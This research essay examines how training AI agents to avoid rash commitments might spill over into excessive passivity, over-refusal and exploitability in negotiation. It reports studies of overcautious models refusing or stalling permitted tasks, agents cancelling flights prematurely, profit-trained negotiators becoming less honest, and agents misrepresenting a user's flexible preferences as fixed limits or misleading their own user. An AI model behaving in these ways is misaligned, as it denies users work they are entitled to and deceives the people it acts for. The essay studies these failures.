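
Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, traced omission bias to a stage of training. They first gave 22 dilemmas to four models and to 285 Americans. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. In the dilemmas about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required them to act, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. Both the omission bias and a separate tendency to answer "no" also appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

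*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version that Meta had fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases. The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues concluded that the biases "likely arise from fine-tuning models for chatbot applications". Since Centaur was fine-tuned too, the cause seems to be what chatbot training rewards rather than fine-tuning in general. Nobody was trying to teach the chatbot inaction, which makes this a real-world case of the spillover that restraint training might cause. But it is one comparison within one model family, and chatbot training rewards many things at once, so the comparison can't show which of them caused the biases.

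In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) attribute models' cognitive biases more to pretraining than to fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each of two pretrained models on its own instruction data and on the other's, then measured 32 biases, including a preference for the status quo. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared only their fine-tuning data.

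The two findings can both be true. Pretraining may determine which biases a model is prone to, while fine-tuning determines how strongly they show. Itzhak and colleagues themselves report large changes after fine-tuning, not always in the same direction. One model's original fine-tuning increased its tendency to overvalue sure things, while the other's reversed that tendency. The same restraint data might therefore make one model much more passive than another, so finding no excess passivity in one model wouldn't rule it out in another.

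### Agents that act too soon

Agents with tools tend to make the opposite mistake. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of simulated workplace tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task, but decline the other or ask for clarification. The tasks differ in a single detail, such as a missing recipient, a broken tool or contradictory documents.

Liu and colleagues define *paired accuracy* as the share of pairs in which an agent handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always refuses scores zero because it gets every act task wrong, and an agent that always acts also scores zero. An agent that guesses, acting with probability *a* regardless of the details, gets both tasks right with probability *a*(1 − *a*), which is at most 25%.

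Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of 17 models at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models got 80.6% of the act tasks and 59.1% of the abstain tasks right. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better on the abstain tasks (79.0%) than on the act tasks (76.5%). When asked to cancel a flight and rebook another, several models cancelled the first flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the reason to stop came up during the task, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen it.

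Chatbots that advise on dilemmas lean towards inaction, while agents with tools lean towards action. One plausible reason is that an agent has an instruction to carry out, so it finishes the task by default, whereas a dilemma comes with no instruction. This difference makes it harder to guess whether a model would be too passive or too hasty before restraint training. A modest push towards waiting could improve an agent that cancels flights too hastily, or the market agents that favoured whichever proposal arrived first, but it might also make the same model's advice on dilemmas worse.

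Paired accuracy can also rise while an agent becomes more passive. Suppose an agent gets 90% of act tasks and 60% of abstain tasks right. If success on one side of a pair is independent of success on the other (Liu and colleagues found the two nearly unrelated), its paired accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. If restraint training changed the two scores to 70% and 85%, paired accuracy would rise to 59.5%, even though the agent would fail three times as many act tasks. This failure, called *over-abstention*, is visible only if the act score is reported separately.

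Some errors that Liu and colleagues count as failed abstentions would also matter for restraint. In 17.8% of the abstain runs, the agent took no harmful action but never said that it was declining or what it needed to know. A user who receives no message can't supply the missing detail, so the agent may wait indefinitely.

### Whether caution costs usefulness

Safety training can make chatbots refuse harmless requests, a problem known as *over-refusal*. Liu and colleagues cite two benchmarks, OR-Bench and XSTest, as evidence of it. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) has the clearest measurement of how much helpfulness agents lose to safety training. Plaut trained four small open models on examples from ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tasks in which a careless agent could do damage. The training used pairs of responses and made the better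 one more likely relative to the worse. Another model then scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

One task asks the agent to give a patient "a larger dosage" of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying how much. Before safety training, one of the models guessed 1,500 mg and entered it, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After the training, it asked for the intended dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. That is a good trade, but the model still became less helpful on this task. Across all the training runs, gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training on both goals at once only moved the models to another point on the line. Some attempts in the training data scored well on both, for example by looking up the missing information and then acting, but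 none of the trained models learned to do this reliably.

Plaut also checked whether caution survives later training for helpfulness. The measure was

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

A value of 1 means that the later stage undid nothing, and 0 means that it undid everything. The average was 0.84, so 84% of the safety gain survived. In the reverse order, almost none of the gain in helpfulness survived safety training, with averages of 0.11 and 0.04 at the two training strengths. This is good news for developers who want lasting caution. But if restraint training behaves the same way, a round of ordinary helpfulness training may not fix an agent that has become passive. Plaut mentions a less interesting explanation, that the helpfulness training was ineffective,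 and has not ruled it out.

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) found a much better trade-off between safety and helpfulness on the same 144 tasks, without any training. They told 12 models to quit a task whenever the models couldn't rule out bad consequences or needed more information. Safety rose by 0.40 points on average and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that quitting was possible raised safety by 0.17. Claude 4 Sonnet did best, quitting 72% of the tasks and raising its safety score from 1.01 to 2.22 with almost no change in helpfulness.

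The average helpfulness loss of 0.03 makes the method look better than it is, because it includes models that almost never quit. Among the five models that quit more than a quarter of the tasks, safety rose by an average of 0.73 and helpfulness fell by an average of 0.15, based on the published scores. GPT-4o's helpfulness fell by 0.31, from 1.16 to 0.85. The scoring may also explain some of the difference from Plaut's results. Bonagiri and colleagues used ToolEmu's own evaluator. Plaut found that its definition of helpfulness largely measures whether the agent completed the task safely, and therefore removed the references to safety. Under the original definition, quitting a dangerous task lowers an agent's helpfulness score less.

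Gemini's results on AgentAbstain are another sign that a model can become much better at holding back without becoming much worse at acting, which Plaut's small models never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 22 percentage points more of the abstain tasks right than Gemini 3 Flash did, and only about one point fewer of the act tasks. The two models differ in many ways besides caution, so this doesn't isolate the effect of any particular training.

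Training that rewards caution in general seems likely to make agents less useful, but this seems avoidable when the agent can tell which situations call for caution. The quitting instructions spelled out four such situations and worked far better than simply permitting the agent to quit. They reduced usefulness only slightly, but this may not carry over to everyday work, because every ToolEmu task was chosen for its risks. Quitting 72% of those tasks may be good judgement, but the same rate would make an agent useless for booking flights.

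### Why restraint is a matter of timing

Refusal training teaches a model to recognize objectionable content, whereas restraint training has to teach it when to commit. A model can judge a request for help with fraud by its content, because the request will be just as objectionable tomorrow. But a proposal to share a reservoir may be worth declining on Monday and signing on Thursday, once the forecast is in. To decide well, the model has to track what it still needs to learn, how long the offer will last and whether it could back out later.

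Current agents seem to pay little attention to whether a task involves changing anything. Liu and colleagues compared tasks in which the agent changes something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, with tasks that only ask for a report. The agents declined 63% of the time in the first kind and 62% in the second. Restraint training that relied on examples of irreversible deals would have to teach this distinction almost from scratch. If it failed, the model might learn the simpler habit of holding back from everything.

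Excessive waiting is also harder to spot than over-refusal. A user who gets a refusal knows at once that the task isn't done and can go elsewhere, but an agent booking a flight that asks one more sensible question looks diligent until the fare expires. A counterpart who notices this habit can exploit it by setting short deadlines.

None of these studies would catch that failure, because nothing in them depends on how long the agent takes. In ToolEmu, the run ends when the agent asks the user a question. The model that asked about the metformin dose would have got the same score whether a doctor replied in a minute or never, and the run didn't test what it would do with the reply. AgentAbstain also treats a request for clarification as the end of the task. Both can show that an agent stops too often, but not that it keeps waiting after the answer has arrived.

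Training examples could have the same gap. In the reservoir example, the agent asks for the forecast and says when it expects to decide. If every example ends there, none of them shows the agent receiving the forecast, finding the terms still acceptable and signing.

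## Exploitability and learned concession

Slow agents lose offers even when nobody is trying to exploit them, and a counterpart who is trying can do more damage. Restraint itself makes an agent more exploitable, because a rival who knows that the agent won't commit first can safely commit before it. Training could make this worse if a model that learns to stop making ultimatums also learns to give in to them.

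### When the other side binds first

Suppose two agents are dividing a pie worth 100, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. One agent makes a binding demand for 80, which leaves its rival to choose between 20 and nothing. If the rival only *best-responds*, meaning that it picks whatever gets it the most given what the other side has already done, it takes the 20. It would also take 1 if the demand had been for 99.

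*The Commitment Races problem* calls agents that choose purely by expected consequences both bullies and cowards, because they threaten whenever they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats regardless of the history behind them. Restraint training that worked exactly as intended would stop such an agent from making threats, but it would still give in to them.

An agent's restraint also removes its rival's main reason for caution. In the earlier example, locking in 60 was worthwhile only if the other AI had less than a one-in-five chance of doing the same. If the rival knows that the agent never locks in, this chance is zero, and the rival can lock in without risking a fight.

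The agent can protect itself without binding itself first by sometimes refusing high demands. Suppose it always accepts a demand for 60 but refuses a demand for 80 with probability *r*. Demanding 80 then gets the rival 80(1 − *r*) on average, compared with 60 for the lower demand. The rival does better with the lower demand once *r* exceeds 1 − 60/80, or 25%.

With the same arithmetic, an agent can push its rival down to an even split. The forum post *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a rule proposed by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under this rule, an agent offered a 6:4 split when 5:5 would be fair accepts with probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than 5 and gains nothing by being greedy. In the pie example, an agent that considers 50 fair would accept a demand for *d* with probability just below 50/*d*.

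| Rival's demand | Refusal rate above which asking for 50 pays the rival more | Agent's average at that rate if the rival makes the demand anyway | What an agent that always accepts would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16.7% | 33.3 | 40 |
| 70 | 28.6% | 21.4 | 30 |
| 80 | 37.5% | 12.5 | 20 |
| 90 | 44.4% | 5.6 | 10 |

The agent loses by refusing whenever a rival makes the demand anyway. The policy benefits the agent only when rivals learn about it beforehand and ask for less. Suppose a share *s* of rivals learn about it and ask for 50, while the rest demand 80 regardless. The agent then averages 50*s* + 12.5(1 − *s*). If *s* is above 20%, this is better than always getting 20.

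An agent could also refuse every demand above 50, but this would be fragile. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. An article on the game points out that two agents with slightly different ideas of fairness, say $5 and $4.99, would get nothing if they refused every split they considered unfair. With graded refusal, agents who honestly disagree lose much less. If two agents each think they deserve 52, a demand for 52 exceeds what the other considers fair by 4, and the other accepts about 92% of the time. They lose about 8% of the pie on average. *Cooperative Oracles* generalises the idea to other games by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't count itself as exploited.

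### Is a disposition to refuse a commitment?

Refusing a demand for 80 means giving up a sure 20, so an agent that reconsiders at the last moment will accept. The refusal deters a rival only if the rival expects the agent to go through with it. So something must stop the agent from reconsidering, and that looks a lot like a binding commitment. If trainers build a disposition to refuse into the model's parameters, the agent has in effect committed about as early as it can, before meeting anyone.

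A strict reading of commitment restraint would then rule out the best defence against agents that lack it. But a disposition to refuse unfair demands, unlike a locked-in demand, harms a counterpart only if the counterpart asks for too much. Two agents that both lock in demands for 60 get nothing, whereas two that both refuse unfair demands split the pie evenly, or lose a few per cent if they disagree about what is fair. Neither is worse off if the other adopts the disposition first, so they have no reason to race.

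Kokotajlo's two AIs, which went to war over rival definitions of bullying, began with something close to this. But they punished more heavily than was needed to make the demand unprofitable, and they could no longer revise their standard of fairness. A restrained agent could hold firmly to the policy of not rewarding locked-in demands while leaving open what a fair share is. Trainers would have to allow for this explicitly, because they might otherwise mistake an example in which the agent says "I don't accept take-it-or-leave-it demands" for a premature commitment.

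Reputation can sometimes protect an agent from threats without any commitment. Kokotajlo describes a board game in which a friend announced, "I commit to making you lose if you do that move", and Kokotajlo refused to comply. Giving in to a schoolyard bully invites more bullying, so even someone who cares only about consequences has a reason to refuse. Kokotajlo doubts that this would protect very powerful AIs, since one devastating threat could outweigh any reputation. It may work better for today's agents, because many copies of the same model negotiate with many counterparts, who can learn how often the model refuses, or just as easily learn that it never does.

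### A tournament of requests and refusals

None of this can help a model that lacks the habit of refusing, and fine-tuning can accidentally destroy that habit. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen AI agents by having them ask each other for money. The *requester* tries to raise funds for a cause. The *holder* has won $100 in a lottery and is instructed to prioritize keeping the money, though it may make reasonable donations. Each side writes up to ten messages. The requester can appeal to emotion or urgency but can't threaten or deceive, and a separate model records any dollar amount the holder explicitly agrees to give. Every agent played every other in both roles, for a total of 1,049 games.

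The amount of money transferred depended far more on which agent held it than on which agent asked for it. The holder's identity explained 47% of the variance and the requester's explained 2%, or 22% and 4% without the most extreme agents. The team also told requesters to plead either for one identifiable person or for a group in crisis. This changed what they wrote a great deal, but holders gave about the same amount either way.

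Few holders gave in gradually. They gave nothing in 47% of games, everything in 11%, and more than half but not everything in only 3%. Holders whose first gift was $5 or less went on to lose everything in 4% of games, compared with 80% for those whose first gift was $25 to $50.

Holders that refused the opening request more often tended to lose less money overall, with a rank correlation of −0.73 across the fifteen agents. The correlation was about the same when the team measured refusals in half of each agent's games and losses in the other half. Every holder that refused at least 75% of opening requests lost less than 13% of its money. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused only 27% of them but still gave away just 10.8% of its money, because its first gifts were small.

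To see whether training could change this habit, Sadab and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant tries to persuade someone about topics such as charity, health or finance. The dialogues are not adversarial, but the assistant is always the one asking, so it almost never says no. As a holder, the original model gave away 12.4% of its money, while the fine-tuned model gave away 83.5%. The change was already visible in the first reply, where the average gift rose from $4.71 to $29.78 and the chance of giving anything from 14% to 71%.

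The training had a much smaller effect on persuasion, the skill it was supposed to teach. As a requester, the fine-tuned model raised 19.8% of the holders' money, compared with 9.1% for the original. But half of the original model's 70 games in that role ended immediately because of technical failures, and in the rest it raised about 18%. A developer who looked only at persuasion would have seen a small improvement and missed the collapse in the other role. Safety tests that use harmful requests would not have detected it either, since asking for a donation is harmless.

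Sadab and colleagues then tried the opposite, training an even smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on 842 replies by two Grok models, all from games in which the requester got nothing. Before this training, Qwen3-4B gave away 94.8% of its money as a holder, and its games lasted 2.4 turns on average. Afterwards it gave away 1.0%. The team also used successful requesters to train a more persuasive version of the same model. This version took 99.0% of the money from the untrained holder but only 2.1% from the trained one.

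### What caused the collapse

The rise from 12.4% to 83.5% is far too large to be noise, but the missing refusals may not be the only cause. Sadab and colleagues had no control corpus of similar dialogues that included refusals. They also removed hedging and added a short empathetic opener to most of the assistant's messages when preparing the data. A model that has learned to open with sympathy might give more money for that reason alone. They ran the original model through an API and the fine-tuned one as a compressed copy on their own machines, which could account for some of the difference. They fully tested only one model against its original version. A second model trained the same way gave away 43.0%, but its original version didn't take part in the tournament.

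The reverse result has a different weakness. The small model was trained only on refusals, for a game where refusing is almost always right, so an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. The team didn't test whether the model would still agree to requests it should accept, so it may have gone from agreeing indiscriminately to refusing indiscriminately.

The instruction to keep the money also matters. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast gave away almost nothing in the tournament. But in the dictator games of *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), where one player alone decides how to split a sum, Grok was among the models that frequently gave away most of it. Some of the differences between holders may therefore come from how strictly each model follows instructions, and an agent without a clear instruction might be easier to exploit than the tournament suggests.

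### Which corpus restraint data would resemble

A training set for restraint could resemble either the persuasion dialogues or the Grok refusals. If it consists mostly of abandoned ultimatums, the model always makes the demands, as the assistant did in the persuasion dialogues, and never has to refuse anyone. Its replies would also tend to soften a position and acknowledge the other side's concerns, much as an empathetic opener does.

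If the set consists mostly of rejected lock-in offers, the model says no in nearly every first reply, as the Grok models did. The reservoir example fits this pattern because the agent immediately declines to install the controller. But it declines only *for now*, so a model might learn to delay its answer instead of refusing, and a counterpart could then ask again. Restraint data would also be full of the hedging that Sadab and colleagues removed from their dialogues, so neither comparison is exact.

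The tournament offers some hope that a model could stop making demands and still withstand them. Across the fifteen agents, success as a requester and success as a holder were almost uncorrelated (0.14). Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was one of the stronger requesters but gave away 30% of its money as a holder. However, fifteen agents are too few to rule out a moderate link, and habits that vary independently between models can still affect each other in training. The persuasion training gave Qwen3-8B practice only at asking, and it wrecked the model's behaviour as a holder.

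### Learning about the other side and conceding anyway

One argument for waiting is that agents can learn about each other before they commit. This helps an agent only if it can use what it learns to its own advantage, and current models often use it to accommodate the other side.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had copies of a large Qwen model negotiate a car sale over ten terms, including the price, delivery date and warranty. In some runs, one side received a ranked list of what the other cared about, and the informed side's written reasoning showed that it understood the list early and accurately. But when only the seller had a list, the buyer ended up better off and the seller worse off than when neither side had one. The seller moved towards what the buyer wanted without getting enough in return. Requiring the agents to name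 something they wanted in exchange for each concession did not make the final deals more efficient.

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found something similar when five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, haggled over groceries. Each side has a price beyond which it should walk away, and the gap between the two prices is the surplus they can share. If only one side knows both prices, game theory predicts that it can take most of the surplus. Instead, the uninformed side took 58% to 70% of it. The informed side tended to concede towards the uninformed side's opening offer when that offer was ambitious.

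In Cosentino and colleagues' experiment, too, the final price depended much more on the first price either side named than on how much each side valued the item. An agent that studies its counterpart and lets it name the first price may therefore do worse than one that opens quickly. Commitment restraint doesn't require an agent to wait, since it can always change an opening offer. But a model that learned restraint too broadly might also hold back from making opening offers, and lose money in ordinary haggling where nobody is trying to make a binding commitment.

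### Cooperation that depends on a word

Some models also cooperate when a purely self-interested player would not. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) studies this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player either cooperates or defects. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither player can gain by changing just its own choice.

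Three larger models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, cooperated in all 50 rounds against copies of themselves when the prompt asked only for an action. Llama-3-8B defected almost every time. Describing the game as a neutral task or rescaling its payoffs left the larger models' cooperation at 89% or more. Renaming the two actions "Circle" and "Square" cut their cooperation to between 36% and 52%.

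Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then used a *logit lens*, which estimates the answer a model favours after each layer. Through about three quarters of Llama-3-8B's layers, defecting is the more likely answer. The probability of cooperating then swings up to 95%, and the final layer lowers it to 39%. Llama-3-70B has the same late swing but ends at 82%. The late swing disappears when the actions have neutral names. In the smaller model, the researchers could set the probability of cooperating anywhere from zero to 92.5% by adjusting its activations along a single direction. The swing was already present before instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to act as an assistant, so that stage can't be its original source.

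When the larger models played against Llama-3-8B, they began to defect in response rather than give in, and the pair settled into mutual defection. A rival that tried to exploit their cooperation would therefore soon lose it.

The result matters for restraint mostly because a word triggered the behaviour. A model trained on examples full of words such as "binding" and "ultimatum" might learn to react to those words rather than to the situation. It could then yield just because a rival calls a price final, but still hand over the town's pumps if the contract describes the controller as a maintenance upgrade. The result may not extend this far, because the models tested are well behind current ones, the games have only two actions per player, and the larger models moved towards defection when they reasoned step by step before choosing.

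### Training for profit

If a model yields too easily, a developer could reward it for bargaining well. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as a buyer of real products. When a negotiation ended in a deal, the reward was

reward = (buyer's budget − final price) / |buyer's budget − seller's cost|

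so a buyer with a budget of $50 who paid $35 for something that cost the seller $30 would get 0.75. Failing to agree earned zero, and offering more than the budget earned −1.

Before training, the model's opening offers were very close to its budget. During the first 12 training iterations, it learned to open much lower. Over the next eight, more negotiations ended in deadlock because it made extreme offers without the skill to argue for them. Later it combined low opening offers with persuasion and well-timed concessions, and it obtained more of the surplus than models over ten times its size. It also did well against sellers instructed to be hostile. Training can therefore fix excessive conceding, at least in price negotiations with a clear measure of success.

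Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen3-8B, for profit, using a reward that made no reference to deception. Another model rated its honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against its own interest). Trained buyers lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus, and their honesty score fell by 0.35. Trained sellers' honesty score fell by as much as 0.72. In one version of the seller training, the average price was higher than the most the untrained buyer should have been willing to pay, so the buyer lost money by making a deal.

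When neither side knew the other's limit, the trained buyers also became slightly more credulous, by 0.11 on a similar scale, across about ten separate training runs. Tougher bargaining thus didn't make them better at doubting what they heard. Misplaced trust can lower an agent's payoffs. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found lasting differences in payoffs between models that treat announcements as binding and models that treat them as cheap talk.

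When a single model learned to negotiate against itself as both buyer and seller, it closed fewer deals than before, and the two sides' combined gains fell by up to 14% of the surplus. Training for profit would therefore be a poor way to offset a tendency to yield. It pushes a model towards extreme demands, which is close to what restraint training is supposed to prevent, and it seems to make the model less honest. These results come from one small model that couldn't reason before answering and never met the same counterpart twice. A model that expected to deal with the same people again might have more reason to be honest.

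### Yielding to users and yielding to rivals

Most research on sycophancy, or yielding to people just because they want it, is about AI yielding to users. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that the concept is loose even there, because different studies have measured agreement with false claims, support for a user's side in a personal conflict or failure to question how a user describes a situation.

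*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests that sycophancy could also explain why agents concede too early to rivals. Developers train models on human ratings, which favour agreeable answers, and an agreeable model may accept a counterpart's framing even when that is unwise. If the same trait makes models yield to both users and rivals, a model that concedes too readily in negotiations after restraint training should also flatter its users more, and existing sycophancy tests could give early warning.

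In the tournament, the holder received the requester's words as part of the "user message", which normally contains a chatbot user's requests, so a model that has learned to please whoever writes there might treat a stranger asking for money as its user. Nobody seems to have tested this by moving the requester's words outside that message.

Yet even towards users, sycophancy may not be a single trait. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared three behaviours: agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with a user who is right, and praising the user. They used only questions that the model could answer correctly without the user's opinion, such as 18 − 12. For each behaviour, they computed a direction by taking the difference between the model's average activations with and without it. The directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical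 in the early layers (cosine similarity 0.99), but their similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25. Adding the direction for wrongful agreement made the model agree with more false claims but hardly changed the other two behaviours.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found less separation between sycophancy and agreement in general. Its sycophancy direction captured both, so steering against it also reduced agreement with true statements, by 30% when the prompt was neutral. The equivalent in bargaining would be an agent that learns to resist bad demands and starts turning down fair offers too. Sycophancy also depended heavily on the prompt's wording, with the model agreeing sycophantically 93% of the time when the prompt was casual, 5% when it was neutral and 2% when it asked for an expert.

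Models could also yield for different reasons. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that some sycophancy is passive accommodation to keep the peace and some is strategic ingratiation to win approval. A passively accommodating model would presumably give in to both users and rivals. A model that wants its user's approval has no reason to give in to a rival, and might bargain harder to impress the user.

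The most direct evidence comes from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which reports on 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games. In some, the agent received a written description of its user's preferences and bargained alone. In others, it could consult a user, played by another model, who also had to approve the final deal. Agents that could consult a user earned 13.7% more on average. They made smaller concessions in six of the seven games and held out longer, averaging 5.0 offers instead of 2.9.

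The same models were thus firmer with a rival when they had a user to answer to, which is hard to explain if they are equally agreeable to everyone. The user's presence alone wasn't enough, because the extra earnings disappeared when the user replied only with neutral phrases such as "I'll leave it to you". Agents seem to have become firmer because of what their users told them, so a willingness to follow the user may even protect an agent against a rival.

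That willingness didn't make the agents faithful to their users. One user described a price as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable. The share of runs in which agents presented flexible preferences as fixed limits rose from 2.9% to 17.4% when a user was present, but this did little to improve the outcome. These false limits are bluffed versions of the commitments that restraint training would discourage. In another run, the agent misled its own user, pressing them to accept a deal by claiming that the seller wouldn't lower the price, though the seller had never said so.

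These results are evidence against a single trait of yielding, but they don't show that the two kinds of yielding are independent. The users were simulated, each model negotiated only against itself, and nobody trained the models to yield and then tested them with both users and rival agents. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes keeping an agent's persona fixed while varying whether its counterpart is a human or an AI. A similar design could have a user and a rival agent make the same unreasonable request, before and after restraint training. If the training made the model give in more to the rival but not to the user, a test for sycophancy towards users would not detect the problem.

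## Making and keeping ordinary promises

An ordinary promise limits what an agent can do later, so a model that learns to be wary of such limits may become wary of promises too. An agent whose word is unreliable loses people who would gladly have worked with it, which is a different harm from losing money to rivals by bargaining badly.

### What separates a promise from a lock-in

Searle (1965), in *What is a Speech Act?*, lists nine conditions for a sincere, non-defective promise. Some apply to any serious conversation. For example, both people must understand the language, and the speaker can't be joking or under threat. Others are specific to promising. The promise must be about the speaker's own future act, since nobody can promise what somebody else will do. The hearer must want the act done, and the speaker must believe this. The speaker must also intend to do it. Searle's "essential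 condition" is that the speaker intends the words to create an obligation to do it.

An agent that tells a colleague "I'll send you the data by Thursday" meets these conditions, at least if an AI can have intentions. An agent that tells a rival "I've instructed my successor never to accept less than 60%" does not, because the rival doesn't want the successor to do that. Searle describes a promise as a pledge to do something for you and a threat as a pledge to do something to you. A teacher who says "I promise you I will fail you if your paper is late" is giving a warning and using "promise" only for emphasis, so a model can't tell promises from threats by looking for that word.

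Lock-ins also differ from promises in that they work even if nobody feels obliged to do anything. A promise leaves the speaker's options open but gives the hearer a claim on the speaker, which the hearer can waive. If the demand for 60% were a promise to the rival, the rival could release the agent from it.

An act can be both a real promise and a lock-in against a rival. Suppose the agent promises its user never to accept less than 60%, then tells the rival about the promise. The promise is real because the user wants it and only the user can waive it, but it also locks the agent in against the rival. Commitment restraint should cover this case, but there is no reason for it to cover the promise to provide data by Thursday, which nobody else will bargain over.

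### Why a promise closes the question

Joseph Raz's *Is There a Reason to Keep Promises?* (2012) starts from the idea that promises create "content-independent" reasons. The colleague can expect the data because the agent promised it, whatever the data is worth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), Raz also holds that a promise gives the speaker both a reason to do the promised act and an *exclusionary reason*, which is a reason not to act on most of the considerations against doing it.

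Suppose that sending the data is worth 10 and that a task worth 12 arrives on Wednesday, when there is time for only one of them. An agent that weighs the two will do the new task. On Raz's account, the promise to send the data rules out acting on the difference between 10 and 12, rather than just adding weight to sending the data. The agent could still act on some other reasons, presumably including a medical emergency. The justification for this exclusion is disputed, and *Is There Value in Keeping a Promise?*, a reply to Raz, argues that his latest explanation faces serious difficulties.

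T. M. Scanlon reaches a similar conclusion without exclusionary reasons. Roughly, he holds that you must do something if you deliberately led someone to expect it, you knew they wanted to be assured of it, and each of you knew that the other understood all this. The exceptions are when they consent to your not doing it or when you have some special justification, and finding a slightly better use for the time would hardly count as one.

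Under both accounts, the speaker can deliberate for as long as they like before promising. Thomas Aquinas, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes on vows, put deliberation first, then a settled purpose, then the promise. Commitment restraint follows the same order. The conflict begins only if the agent keeps deliberating afterwards as though it had promised nothing. Thomas Hobbes wrote that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound", because he can release himself whenever he likes. An agent that releases itself each time it reconsiders is in much the same position, even if it made the promise to somebody else.

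### Two ways restraint could spread

The simpler spillover is a form of over-abstention in which the agent declines to make harmless promises. For example, when someone asks for the data by Thursday, the agent says it would rather not commit to a date.

In the other case, the agent makes the promise readily but later decides afresh whether to keep it. The colleague plans around Thursday and learns on Friday that the agent did something else it judged better. The agent may have meant what it said on Monday, so testing only how it makes promises would miss the problem.

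Examples in which the agent rejects lock-in offers could teach the first habit. Examples in which it abandons ultimatums carry the second risk, especially if it has already announced the ultimatum and is being trained to withdraw it. The trainers see this as escaping a rash commitment, but the agent is also going back on its word after thinking again.

Trainers might want an agent to reopen some commitments. An agent that discovers it has locked itself into a dangerous demand should look for a way out, because the demand endangers others. That reason doesn't apply to a promise to send a colleague data, which puts the colleague in no danger.

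### What unreliable promises cost

Suppose a partner gains 10 by relying on a promise that the agent keeps, loses 5 by relying on one that it breaks, and gets nothing by not relying on it. If the agent keeps its promises with probability *p*, relying is worth

10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5

on average. This is positive only when *p* is above one third.

If the agent keeps 90% of its promises, relying on each one is worth 8.5 to its partner on average. Suppose restraint training leads the agent to reopen its promises, so that it keeps only 60%. The partner should still rely on the agent, but each promise is now worth only 4. At 30%, relying on a promise loses 0.5 on average, so a partner who knows the rate stops relying on the agent altogether. The agent's promises are then worth nothing to that partner, including the 30% it would have kept. A partner who hasn't noticed the change keeps relying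 on the agent and takes the average loss each time.

The threshold rises with what the partner has at stake. In general, relying pays when *p* exceeds the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. With the gain fixed at 10:

| Partner's loss from a broken promise | Reliability above which relying pays | Value of relying if the agent keeps 95% | Value if it keeps 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 9.25 | 7.75 |
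| 10 | 50% | 9 | 7 |
| 40 | 80% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 90% | 5 | −5 |

A drop in reliability from 95% to 85% barely affects the first partner, but the last partner, who perhaps has to hire a hall relying on the promise, can no longer use the agent. A spillover too small to notice in casual use could therefore matter a great deal in more serious work.

Declining to promise can do just as much harm. An agent that says "I can't commit, but I'll try" and then delivers 90% of the time gives up the whole expected gain of 8.5 if the partner takes its words to mean a chance below one third. A broken promise leaves the partner 15 worse off than a kept one, because the partner misses the gain of 10 and also loses 5. The partner is only 10 worse off if the agent admits, before the partner has spent anything, that it won't deliver.

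### Announcements the models did not write

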